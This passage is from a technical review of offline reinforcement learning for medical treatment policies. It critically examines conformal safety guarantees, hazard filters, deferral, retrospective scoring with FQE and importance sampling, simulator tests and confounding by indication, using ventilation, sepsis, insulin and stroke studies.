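when the scores are in ascending order. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th of the original 99. If that score is 0.95, the method keeps every setting with a predicted probability of at least 0.05, and 90% of the time the clinician's choice will be among them.

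Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi built a policy called ConformalDQN on this idea in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024). They used data from 29,270 ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV, with the same four-hour steps and 343 combinations of settings as DeepVent. One network estimates action values by double deep Q-learning, and another predicts the clinicians' choices. The policy picks the highest-value combination that passes the threshold. They set the threshold from 23,605 time steps in 2,927 held-out patients, with an error rate of 15%.

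They scored the result with FQE, using a reward for 90-day survival. They then converted the scores to survival rates by checking how often patients with similar values had survived.

| Policy | FQE value | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.491 | 74.9% |
| DeepVent's method (CQL) | 0.581 | 81.7% |
| ConformalDQN | 0.639 | 83.9% |

If these estimates were right, ConformalDQN would cut mortality by more than a third, from 25.1% to 16.1%. That is nearly as hard to believe as DeepVent's original estimate. The estimates also seem to depend heavily on the data and the evaluation. DeepVent's lead over physicians was 0.24 in its original study on MIMIC-III, but only 0.09 here.

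Eghbali and colleagues also report that ConformalDQN's values had a stronger negative correlation with mortality than those of CQL (−0.56 compared with −0.43). This shows that the network can identify patients who are likely to die, but not that its settings would save them, because a good predictor of death would have the same correlation even if it gave no useful advice.

### What the guarantee covers

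The 85% guarantee covers whether the list of permitted settings contains the clinician's choice, not whether the patient benefits from the setting ConformalDQN picks from the list. A mistake that clinicians commonly make passes the threshold, and the threshold may exclude the right setting for a patient who needs an unusual one.

The guarantee is also an average. Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary and 10% are unusual, and the list contains the clinician's choice in 90% of the ordinary cases but only 40% of the unusual ones. The average is

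$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85$$

so the method keeps its promise while failing in most of the unusual cases. Eghbali and colleagues suggest that future versions adapt the uncertainty estimate to the patient's state, which might help.

If another hospital uses the same threshold and half its cases are unusual, the list will contain the clinician's choice only $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 65\%$ of the time. The hospital can't detect this drop from the calculation, because the threshold still comes from the old cases. The argument about rankings works only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, so the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Using the policy can cause such a shift, because its settings may put patients in states that were rare under clinicians' treatment.

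This weakens the claim by Eghbali and colleagues that the method becomes more conservative with unfamiliar patients. They support the claim by showing that the value estimates for unusual patients stayed below 1, which is the same easy test that DeepVent passed.

ConformalDQN's rule for unfamiliar states is a bigger problem. If no setting passes the threshold, it chooses the one with the highest action value out of all 343. This can happen when the network can't predict what clinicians would do and assigns a low probability to every setting. The restriction then no longer applies in the cases where extrapolation error is most likely. A safer version would stop and call a clinician, which would need only a small change to the code.

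### Recognising unfamiliar patients

A system must detect that a patient's state is unlike those in its training records before it can refuse to choose a treatment. A simple detector checks whether each measurement lies within the range in those records. It would catch an impossible blood pressure, but not an unusual combination of ordinary values. A better detector measures how far the patient's whole state is from the most similar recorded states, though someone must still decide how much each measurement counts towards that distance.

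Yu and colleagues suggest using their ventilation policy's uncertainty score as a warning flag. A small part of the network outputs a number for each step in the patient's recent history, and the score is the variance of those numbers. This seems to measure how much the patient's condition is changing more than how unfamiliar it is. A patient with a rare but stable condition could get nearly the same number at every step, giving a score close to zero, while a patient with a common but fast-changing illness could score high.

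Training may weaken the score further. The score multiplies the penalty on unfamiliar treatments, so a network can reduce its penalty by lowering the score. Unless the software prevents this, training pushes the score towards zero, even for patients who should trigger a warning.

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose 2% of patients are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar patients.

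When the system is unsure, it can offer every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best, instead of recommending one or none. If three doses have estimated values of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60, a margin of 0.05 keeps the first two, and the clinician can choose between them using information the policy lacks. This helps only if the estimates are roughly right, because extrapolation error can inflate the values of bad doses and leave the clinician with only those to choose from.

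*Deferral* means giving no recommendation and leaving the decision to the clinician. In a closed loop, the patient needs treatment until the clinician responds, so the system must fall back on something simple, such as the last safe dose or a standard protocol. How well deferral works depends on how much time the clinician has. An oncologist usually has days to reconsider a dose of chemotherapy, whereas an anaesthetist may have a minute or two to respond to a fall in blood pressure.

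### Finding the hazards first

Designers can only protect against dangers they have thought of, so safety engineers use structured methods to look for them. For *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) brought together two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers. The team went through each step of sepsis treatment and asked what would happen if someone left it out or did it unnecessarily, late or incorrectly.

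Researchers examined one hazard in detail, a sudden large change in vasopressor dose. They listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube, a nurse's miscalculation and a doctor accepting bad advice because of automation bias. Only five concerned the design of the learned policy. Testing the policy alone would miss most of the other 14.

The team then counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one hazardous change in dose, which they defined as a change of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one dose to the next. Under clinicians' treatment, 3% of patients had such a change, compared with 35% under a previously published policy. The team retrained the policy with a penalty for these changes and added the latest change in dose to its inputs, which reduced the figure to 8%.

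That is a large improvement, and it uncovered a defect that an average score could easily hide. But Jia and colleagues required the policy to be "close to clinician practice", and they consider this requirement met even though the rate is still nearly three times the clinicians'. The threshold also excludes jumps between the policy's lowest non-zero dose (0.04) and its highest (0.786), because the difference is 0.746.

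Jia and colleagues put their evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "the risk from vasopressors is under control", into smaller claims until specific evidence supports each one. Several British industries must produce safety cases, and the National Health Service in England requires them for its computer systems. A regulator can use one to see which claims have weak support. Jia and colleagues' safety case is complete for only one hazard.

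Festor and colleagues applied a similar method to the AI Clinician. They worked with expert clinicians to define four situations in which a particular decision would probably be dangerous, then counted how often the clinicians recorded in MIMIC-III had made that decision.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
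| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Clinicians made 21,489 of these decisions and the original AI Clinician made 20,079. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each one reduced its total to 18,929. This is 12% below the clinicians' total, but the policy still makes thousands of decisions its designers call dangerous, so it needs a filter as well as a penalty.

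A strict filter would override good decisions too, because some of the clinicians' "dangerous" choices were probably right. Festor and colleagues say that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, or deliberately raised it in patients with bleeding around the brain. Despite efforts to exclude them, the data also include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat.

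The policy's retrospective score fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the clinicians scored 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, but these scores are poor evidence for that. If survival still added 100 points and death subtracted 100, as in the original AI Clinician, a score of 0 would mean that about half the clinicians' patients died, whereas less than a quarter did in the original data.

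### Hazards that nobody listed

A filter catches only the hazards someone has specified. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out many, such as giving fluids rapidly to someone with heart failure. A filter built from their list would also miss sudden changes in vasopressor dose, the main hazard in the other study, although Jia worked on both.

Rules with sharp cut-offs also miss unsafe actions that fall just short of the cut-off. Festor and colleagues define the maximum fluid dose as more than 240 ml an hour, so their rule would not flag 230 ml an hour, even in a patient with severe fluid overload.

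Supporters reply that the list is supposed to grow. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) propose showing clinicians individual patients for whom a policy recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment. Clinicians can spot dangers nobody had written down, and designers can then change the study or add a rule. This is a good answer for errors that look strange to an expert, but it works less well for a dose that looks reasonable and is slightly wrong for thousands of patients. A filter is unlikely to catch that error either.

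### When a filter changes the treatment

A filter that changes a fifth of decisions is part of the treatment rather than a backup that rarely acts. If the filter of Zhang and Mi changed each decision independently with a probability of 21%, a patient's chance of going through ten decisions without a change would be $0.79^{10}$, or about 9%. More than 90% of patients would have at least one decision changed from what the original policy recommended, so that policy's score would be a poor guide to their outcomes.

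Decisions that the filter leaves unchanged may also be wrong. An action value assumes that the policy will make every later choice. Suppose the policy withholds fluid now because the action value assumes a large dose of vasopressor at the next step. If the filter then blocks the vasopressor, the patient gets neither, and the decision to withhold fluid no longer makes sense.

Designers can fix much of this by training and evaluating the policy and filter as one system. If they apply the filter during training, the maximum in the Q-learning update covers only permitted treatments, so the action values reflect the rules. Replacing an unusual recommendation with a guideline treatment may also improve coverage, because clinicians give guideline treatments more often. But the evaluation is retrospective, so missing information and confounding could still bias it.

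### Handing over the hardest patients

Refusal sends the most difficult cases to clinicians, possibly while the patient is deteriorating. An anaesthetist who takes over after an alarm then has to work out how the patient responded to earlier doses, which they would already know if they had been adjusting the pump all along.

Refusal can also make a policy look safer than it is, so a fair evaluation must count the patients the policy refused. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients are especially hard to treat. When clinicians treat everyone, 40 of the 100 die, along with 81 of the other 900, which makes 121 deaths. Now suppose a policy treats the 900, of whom 72 die, but hands the other 100 over to clinicians so late that 50 die. The policy's own mortality is 8%, compared with the clinicians' 9% for the same kind of patient, yet total deaths have risen to 122.

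Supporters can answer that clinicians already treat these patients, so refusal needn't make anything worse if it comes early enough. A system could decline unsuitable patients before treatment starts, as Neckebroek and colleagues did through their exclusion criteria. It could also warn the clinician before a patient reaches a state poorly covered by its training data. This design is sensible, but it depends on detecting trouble in advance, which the methods of Eghbali and colleagues and Yu and colleagues have not been shown to do in patients.

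## Do retrospective scores predict real performance?

A retrospective score is a prediction of how a policy will perform, and the direct way to check it is to run the policy. Researchers can seldom do that with patients, but they can do it in a simulator. They record a simulated clinician treating simulated patients, train and score a policy on those records alone, then let the policy treat new simulated patients and compare the result with the score.

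### How regrouping time reverses cause and effect

Frost and colleagues ran such a test for insulin infusions, which staff adjust to reach a measured target, much as an anaesthetist adjusts propofol. They suspected that averaging records over equal blocks of time was damaging both the policies and their scores.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has the following afternoon:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
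| 09:00 | Glucose is 7 mmol/L, insulin is running at 2 units an hour |
| 11:00 | Glucose is still 7 |
| 13:00 | Glucose has jumped to 14 |
| 13:14 | A nurse raises the insulin to 5 units an hour |
| 15:00 | Glucose has fallen to 10 |

A researcher who uses four-hour blocks gets an average glucose of 7 for 08:00 to 12:00 and 12 for 12:00 to 16:00. The average insulin rate in the second block is about 4.1 units an hour. Researchers are advised to pair each block's treatment with the measurements from the block before, because the decision-maker could not have known about later ones. The training data therefore records a glucose of 7 as the state, an increase in insulin from 2 to 4.1 as the action, and a glucose of 12 as the result. The glucose spike actually led to the extra insulin, which brought the glucose down, but the regrouped data shows a patient with normal glucose whose level rose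 sharply after extra insulin.

Pairing the treatment with measurements from the same block would cause a different error. The nurse would appear to have known at 13:14 about the 15:00 reading of 10, which the extra insulin had helped to produce.

To find out how often the order is reversed, Frost and colleagues took 12,238 patients on insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin (39,342 pairs, typically 14 minutes apart) and low readings followed by a reduction or a stop (2,049 pairs, typically 8 minutes apart). More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single block, and the share grew as the blocks got longer. This is roughly what one would expect. If readings come at random times, a reading and a response $L$ minutes apart share a block of $W$ minutes with probability

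$$1 - \frac{L}{W}$$

which for a gap of 14 minutes is 77% with one-hour blocks and 94% with four-hour blocks. Shortening the blocks to an hour therefore doesn't help much when staff respond within minutes.

Averaging also hides dangerous readings. A glucose of 3, which needs urgent treatment, and a later reading of 9 average to a healthy 6. If a nurse changes the infusion several times within a block, averaging merges the changes into a single decision that the nurse never made.

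### A trial on 30 simulated patients

Frost and colleagues ran the trial in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a set of mathematical models of glucose regulation, meal and insulin absorption, the glucose sensor and the pump. The FDA accepts the simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin devices. The version in this trial has 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Eighteen supplied the training data, six were used to decide when to stop training, and six were kept for the final test.

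The simulated clinician was a program that had learned by trial and error on the virtual patients. Frost and colleagues used an unfinished version, at 70% to 80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement. It chose an infusion rate, held it for a random period of between 10 minutes and two hours, and then chose again. Each course lasted 48 hours unless glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L, which ended the course and carried a 10,000-point penalty.

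The researchers prepared the resulting records in four ways. One version kept the decisions at their original times. Another split every infusion into 10-minute steps and treated each as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour became six decisions. The other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour blocks, respectively. The researchers trained policies on each version using behavioural cloning, implicit Q-learning and CQL, and repeated every combination 50 times from different random starting points.

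Learning from unequal intervals needs only a small change to the usual method. If the next decision comes $\Delta t$ steps later, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ adds up the discounted rewards during the interval and $V(s')$ is the value of the state at the next decision. With $\gamma = 0.99$ for each 10 minutes, the later value counts for 94% after an hour and 89% after two.

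The table compares how the policies from implicit Q-learning and CQL performed on the test patients with what FQE had predicted.

| Training data | Return when run | Return predicted by FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Well above the simulated clinician | Close to the return achieved |
| 10-minute steps | At best slightly above the simulated clinician | Close to the return achieved |
| Two-hour blocks | No better than the simulated clinician | 1.5 to 3 times too high |
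| Four-hour blocks | Below the simulated clinician, and up to 60% below policies trained on the original timing | 1.5 to 3 times too high |

A researcher with only the four-hour data would have seen a large predicted improvement and might have proposed a trial, even though the policy was worse than the treatment it was meant to replace. FQE did not reveal the problem because it was trained on the same distorted rows as the policy.

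Imitation did not make the policies safe either. When policies were trained by behavioural cloning on the two-hour and four-hour data, nearly every course ended early with extreme glucose. This matters for the argument that staying close to clinical practice keeps a policy safe, because a policy can stay close only to practice as it appears in the data.

The return is an imperfect measure of safety here too. Under the published formula, 10 minutes at an ideal glucose level adds about 51 points, while 10 minutes at 2.2 mmol/L, low enough to cause a seizure, subtracts only about 19. Frost and colleagues therefore also reported the time patients spent in the target range and how often courses ended early. Only the policies trained on the original timing consistently improved both.

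### Which policies this affects

Part of the loss comes from a mismatch in schedules. Policies trained on four-hour blocks had to decide every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, whereas FQE had in effect scored them on a four-hour schedule. A hospital could impose a four-hour schedule, but it would then have to leave a deteriorating patient's infusion unchanged until the next decision was due.

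The random intervals also differ from real care, in which staff come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their simulated patients have few measurements, which may make averaging more harmful than it would be with a full hospital record. The 60% figure should therefore not be carried over to other treatments. But the reversal of cause and effect doesn't depend on the simulator, since Frost and colleagues also found it in real patients.

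VentAI, DeepVent, ConformalDQN and the AI Clinician all learned from data in four-hour blocks and scored highly on data prepared the same way. Nobody has measured how much regrouping contributes to those scores. A clinician may change the oxygen setting within minutes of a fall in saturation, so the same reversal seems likely in ventilation records.

The propofol records of Cai and colleagues are one minute apart, so there is little chance of reversal. But they resemble the 10-minute insulin data, because an infusion that an anaesthetist leaves unchanged for 20 minutes appears as 20 decisions. In the insulin trial, policies trained on the 10-minute data did worse than those trained on the original timing, even when they could decide every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions give a policy more chances to err and drift into unfamiliar states. The chemotherapy records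 follow treatment cycles and need no regrouping.

### DeepVent on 98 simulated patients

Yu and colleagues compared retrospective scores with simulated results for mechanical ventilation policies. They tested the policies on *digital twins*, which are physiological simulations calibrated to patient data. The equations model the flow of air through the airways into the air sacs, and the movement of oxygen and carbon dioxide through the blood and tissues. The researchers created 98 twins with respiratory failure by varying values such as lung stiffness, airway resistance and blood gases within ranges calibrated on patients in Aachen.

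Their policy, T-CQL, is a version of CQL that takes in a patient's recent history and ties its penalty to an uncertainty score. They compared it with batch-constrained Q-learning, a double deep Q-network and a version of DeepVent that controlled the same five ventilator settings. A twin met the safety limits if its arterial oxygen pressure was at least 60 mmHg, its carbon dioxide pressure at most 60 mmHg, and its peak airway pressure at most 35 cmH₂O.

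| Policy | FQE score | Safety limits met | Driving pressure reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |
| Double deep Q-network | excluded | 22.4% | 20.4% |

DeepVent scored far higher than the clinicians on fitted Q evaluation (FQE). On the digital twins, however, it met the safety limits less often than the clinicians did, and less often than batch-constrained Q-learning, which had a lower FQE score than DeepVent. Yu and colleagues conclude that retrospective evaluation is unreliable for treatments that change over time.

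The two columns can only be compared indirectly, because the FQE score estimates a return based on survival, while the test on the twins measures blood gases and airway pressure. A policy could in principle save more lives while breaching the limits on these measures more often, although this seems unlikely, since low oxygen and high airway pressure can harm patients. FQE can predict any reward, so the researchers could have tested it more fairly by using it to estimate how often each policy would meet the limits and then checking that estimate on the twins.

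The clinicians' 43.9% is also hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues don't explain how they ran the clinicians' policy on the twins. A doctor at the bedside would respond to falling oxygen, but fixed settings copied from other patients' treatment could not.

T-CQL's lead is small. If the percentages count twins, it kept 47 of the 98 within the limits, compared with 43 for the clinicians' policy. Even if it succeeded with all of the clinicians' 43 and four more, chance alone would produce a four-to-none split in one direction or the other one time in eight. DeepVent kept 34 within the limits. If it failed with nine of the clinicians' 43 and gained none, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 256, but if it failed with 20 and gained 11, the chance would be about one in seven. The paper's standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 3 points, don't show whether these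 differences are due to chance, because they describe variation between repeated runs rather than between patients. Whatever its rank, T-CQL is not a safe policy on this test, because it left 51 twins outside the limits.

One retrospective check, a crude test for impossible values, did identify the most dangerous policy, though it did not flag DeepVent. The double deep Q-network's value estimates exceeded the highest possible return, so Yu and colleagues excluded it from the FQE comparison, and it performed worst on the twins by a wide margin.

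### Invented diseases and randomised records

The insulin and ventilation studies evaluated policies with FQE. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tested importance sampling on a benchmark of invented diseases. Each disease has 16 hidden states and 16 possible treatments, and each treatment can cure only a few of the states. The policy sees eight symptoms, which overlap between states, and has up to eight attempts to bring the patient into remission. Returns are scaled so that the maximum is 100, and an adverse event ends the course with a large penalty.

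The training data came from a simulated trial with 131,072 patients for each of eight diseases, far more than in any real trial of this kind. The trial assigned treatments partly at random, favouring those that worked better on average. Assignment did not depend on the patient's condition, so there was no confounding by indication.

Hargrave and colleagues compared seven learning methods with a simulated clinician who represents the standard of care. The clinician knows how well each treatment works on average and avoids treatments that would worsen already severe symptoms, but can't identify the hidden state. The last two columns of the table give the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error, for weighted importance sampling and for a simple regression on patients' returns.

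| Policy | Return when run | Adverse events per 10,000 patients | Error, importance sampling | Error, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.0 | 20 | 10.7 | 106.4 |
| Deep Q-network | 75.2 | 25 | 10.9 | 93.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 72.5 | 22 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 31 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| Standard of care | 39.3 | 31 | – | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 18.5 | 45 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 36 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
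| EDAC | 2.4 | 46 | 61.4 | 23.0 |

Three offline-trained methods achieved much higher returns than the standard of care and caused fewer adverse events, although they were not trained specifically to avoid such events. These results suggest that offline learning can work when there is enough varied data.

The scores were much less satisfactory. They were accurate for behavioural cloning and for AWAC, a method that imitates recorded treatments while favouring those that turned out well. Both policies agreed most often with the trial's choices and were worse than the standard of care. For the policies worth using, the regression's typical error was at least 46.9 points, more than the difference between CQL and the standard of care. Weighted importance sampling did better for CQL and the deep Q-network, but its error for implicit Q-learning was 35.0, larger than that policy's true advantage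 of 33.2.

Much of the difficulty is that few patients receive the treatments a policy would choose for several decisions in a row. If each of 16 treatments were equally likely, a fixed policy would match about 512 of the 131,072 patients for two decisions, 32 for three and two for four. The estimate is therefore weakest for patients who need many attempts. In intensive-care records, clinicians favour a few treatments, so a policy can agree with them more often, but the courses of treatment are also much longer than eight decisions.

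Performance also depended on the amount of data. As the dataset grew, the deep Q-network was the first method to beat the standard of care, but it needed 2,048 patients to do so. The largest real trial of this design had 2,876. With fewer than 256 patients, the network did worse than random treatment. These thresholds come from invented diseases and can't be applied directly to colon cancer, but they are a reason to doubt a policy trained on 27 patients.

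The policies' returns also depended on the source of the training data. For one of the diseases, Hargrave and colleagues also trained policies on records produced by the standard of care, which are closer to what a hospital has. CQL's return fell from 79.4 to 54.3, not far above the standard of care's 47.8. TD3+BC stayed slightly above the standard of care at 49.5, implicit Q-learning fell below it at 42.6, and the deep Q-network dropped to −59.6. Good clinicians repeat what usually works, so their records contain few examples of other treatments.

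### Simulators are models too

All these results depend on simulators, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other model, and the people who build them have a stake in the outcome. Some of the T-CQL team had developed the lung simulator over many years, and the team trained T-CQL to reduce driving pressure, one of the outcomes they then measured on the twins. Frost and colleagues recommend learning from the original timing, and they designed their simulator to have irregularly timed decisions. These connections don't make the results wrong, but a test by another group on another simulator would be more persuasive.

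A simulator learned from the same records as the policy is a still weaker test, as with the sepsis policy of Yan and colleagues. In *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study that plans sepsis treatment with a digital twin, the policy could do well merely by exploiting the model used to test it. To guard against this, the researchers made the policy plan with a less accurate version of the twin and tested it on the better one. The policy performed only modestly worse and still outperformed the clinicians' policy. This precaution is useful, but two models trained on the same hospital's records can share a mistake. The lung twins are less likely to share mistakes with the policies they test, because their equations come from physiology and they were calibrated on data from Aachen, while the policies learned from records in Boston.

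Simulators are better at showing that an evaluation method is bad than at showing that one is good. EpiCare has no missing measurements and no doctors acting on unrecorded information, so these problems can't explain a method's failure there. Hargrave and colleagues argue that a method that fails in EpiCare would do no better in a real clinic. This is plausible, though a policy might be easier to score for a disease with fewer treatments and more agreement between the policy and clinicians.

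FQE was well calibrated on the original insulin data, but this result may not generalise because the conditions were favourable. The training set held 10 million 10-minute steps, or about 190 years of continuous treatment, and the simulated clinician acted only on information that the policy also received. FQE can clearly work under those conditions. EpiCare doesn't contradict this, because Hargrave and colleagues tested a simpler regression method instead of FQE.

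### When a score is informative

Scores can be useful for ranking policies even if they are all too high. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) compared several retrospective methods for choosing among sepsis policies and found that FQE consistently gave the best ranking, though it required a lot of computation. A ranking is enough to decide which candidate deserves further testing, but it can't establish that the top-ranked policy is better than the clinicians, because their score usually comes from recorded outcomes and so isn't inflated by the model in the same way. In the ventilation study, FQE correctly ranked T-CQL above the other learned policies, but it also ranked all three above the clinicians, when only T-CQL outperformed them on the twins.

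Every retrospective score requires records that adequately cover the treatments the policy would choose and include the information that guided clinicians. A score deserves most weight when the records also keep their original timing and the dataset is large relative to the number of decisions. Coverage is hardest to achieve for policies with the largest predicted gains, because a large gain usually requires a large departure from practice.

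Before making a claim, researchers could estimate the score's likely error by building a simulator with as many patients as their dataset, the same irregular timing and a policy that departs from practice by a similar amount. They could then compare the score with the policy's true performance in the simulator. If the score is typically off by 10 points and the predicted gain is 40, the gain is probably real under the simulator's assumptions. If the score is typically off by 35 points and the predicted gain is 33, it can't show which policy is better.

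*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, criticises researchers for describing a high estimated return as a clinical improvement. A low score can be more informative than a high one, because training favours treatments whose value the data overstate. If a policy still scores worse than clinicians on those same data, there is seldom a good reason to try it on patients.

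## Can records and rewards show what helps the patient?

Hospital records, unlike a simulator, can't show how far a policy's estimated score is from its true performance. Two errors can remain however many patients the records cover. An algorithm may attribute outcomes to a treatment when the illness caused them, and the reward may leave out harm that appears later.

### When a useful drug looks harmful

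Confounding by indication arises because doctors give treatments to the patients who seem to need them. Suppose a drug reduces deaths in every kind of patient, and doctors give it mostly to those who are severely ill:

| Illness | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

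The drug helps patients in both rows, but it seems to raise overall mortality from 16% to 25% because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill. Mortality would be 17.5% if everyone received the drug and 25% if nobody did.

A policy whose state includes severity can compare similar patients and learn to use the drug. If severity is missing from the state, the algorithm has only the bottom row to learn from, and it learns to withhold the drug. Adding patients in the same proportions only makes the wrong answer more precise. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

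Kihun Rhee's *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes a real example from a Korean stroke registry. Doctors give anticoagulants to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to prevent strokes. In the registry, the recurrence rate within three months was about one percentage point higher among patients who received the drugs, even after statistical adjustment. These patients had also had more severe initial strokes (an average of 6.8 on a standard severity scale, compared with 4.2), and only 527 patients had not received the drugs. Rhee attributes the difference to confounding by indication and warns against concluding that anticoagulants cause recurrences.

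The bias can grow when treatment involves several decisions. Suppose severity stays the same throughout, nobody records it, and at each decision doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Suppose also that the death rates in the table apply to patients who get the drug every time or never. Importance sampling scores a policy of always treating on the patients whom doctors always treated, and these are increasingly the severe cases:

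| Decisions | Severe cases among the always treated | Estimated mortality, always treat | Estimated mortality, never treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 94% | 28.5% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 98% | 29.6% | 10.5% |

The true death rates are still 17.5% and 25%, but after three decisions the better policy appears to result in nearly three times as many deaths as the worse one.

A patient's response to treatment can cause the same problem. If doctors give a second dose only when the first has failed, patients who receive two doses will do worse than those who receive one, even if the second dose helps. Q-learning can account for this, but only if the records show that the first dose had failed, because it estimates the value of each dose from the patient's recorded state when the doctor gave it.

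### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Rhee set out to test whether offline learning could improve on doctors' choice of drugs after an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients whom 20 Korean hospitals admitted after a change of guidelines in April 2018. A policy chooses among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main reward uses the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

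$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3\,[\text{death}] + 0.1\,[\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is +0.1 for a patient with no symptoms, −0.5 for one with a score of 3, and −1.3 for one who dies.

The study first compared five learning methods on the same reward: CQL, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, behavioural cloning, and a decision transformer, which treats a course of treatment as a sequence to predict. There was no evidence that any of them outperformed the doctors, and implicit Q-learning did slightly worse. The study tried 14 rewards, but the main comparison below used only CQL. The gains are FQE estimates of the policy's value minus the doctors'.

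| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis removed from the outcome only, penalty kept | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | – |
| Prognosis removed from both the outcome and the penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |

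To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 characteristics, leaving out the treatments. The corrected reward depends on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. It is about +0.17 for a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3, and −0.17 for one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2. The original reward would have been higher for the second patient than for the first.

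A researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a highly statistically significant improvement. But even that gain was only about 0.06 of a point on the mRS, and the smallest difference that matters to patients is usually taken to be one point.

In what Rhee calls *reward-embedded confounding*, the outcome mostly reflects how ill the patient was on arrival, and the evaluation counts this as an effect of treatment. But a patient's prognosis on arrival doesn't depend on what a policy does later, so subtracting it shifts every policy's true score by the same amount and leaves the difference between any two policies unchanged. If the estimated difference changes, at least one of the estimates was wrong. The regression is a likely source of the error. The prognosis model explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes, while treatment probably explains very little, so a small error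 in estimating how ill patients were can be larger than the effect of the drugs.

The rows compare different policies as well as different rewards, because CQL learned a new policy for each reward. The corrected reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. When only the outcome was corrected, the policy looked worse than the doctors. The estimates therefore moved from a gain to a loss and then to almost nothing, which is good evidence that the original gain was fragile but weaker evidence that the true gain is zero.

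The prognosis model may also have removed some real benefit. The paper describes the model's inputs as available at admission. But it reports removing discharge scores and length of stay from the same list when selecting the policy's inputs, and reports no such step for the prognosis model. If discharge scores stayed in, the model subtracted any improvement that treatment had already produced in hospital. Rhee estimated, partly by adding artificial treatment effects to the data, that the correction removes at most 27% of a true effect. The artificial effects could not reveal this problem because they changed the three-month scores but not the discharge scores.

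Several other analyses gave similar results. For outcomes at one year in 35,744 patients, correction reduced the estimated gain from +0.0133 to −0.0004. A simpler method, without reinforcement learning, estimated the effect of statins by training one outcome model on treated patients and another on untreated ones. Removing prognosis cut its estimate by 75%. Before correction, hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy seemed to have more to gain from it (a correlation of −0.495 between agreement and gain), but this pattern almost disappeared after correction (−0.026). These analyses all use the same registry, and most depend on the same prognosis model, so they are not independent confirmation.

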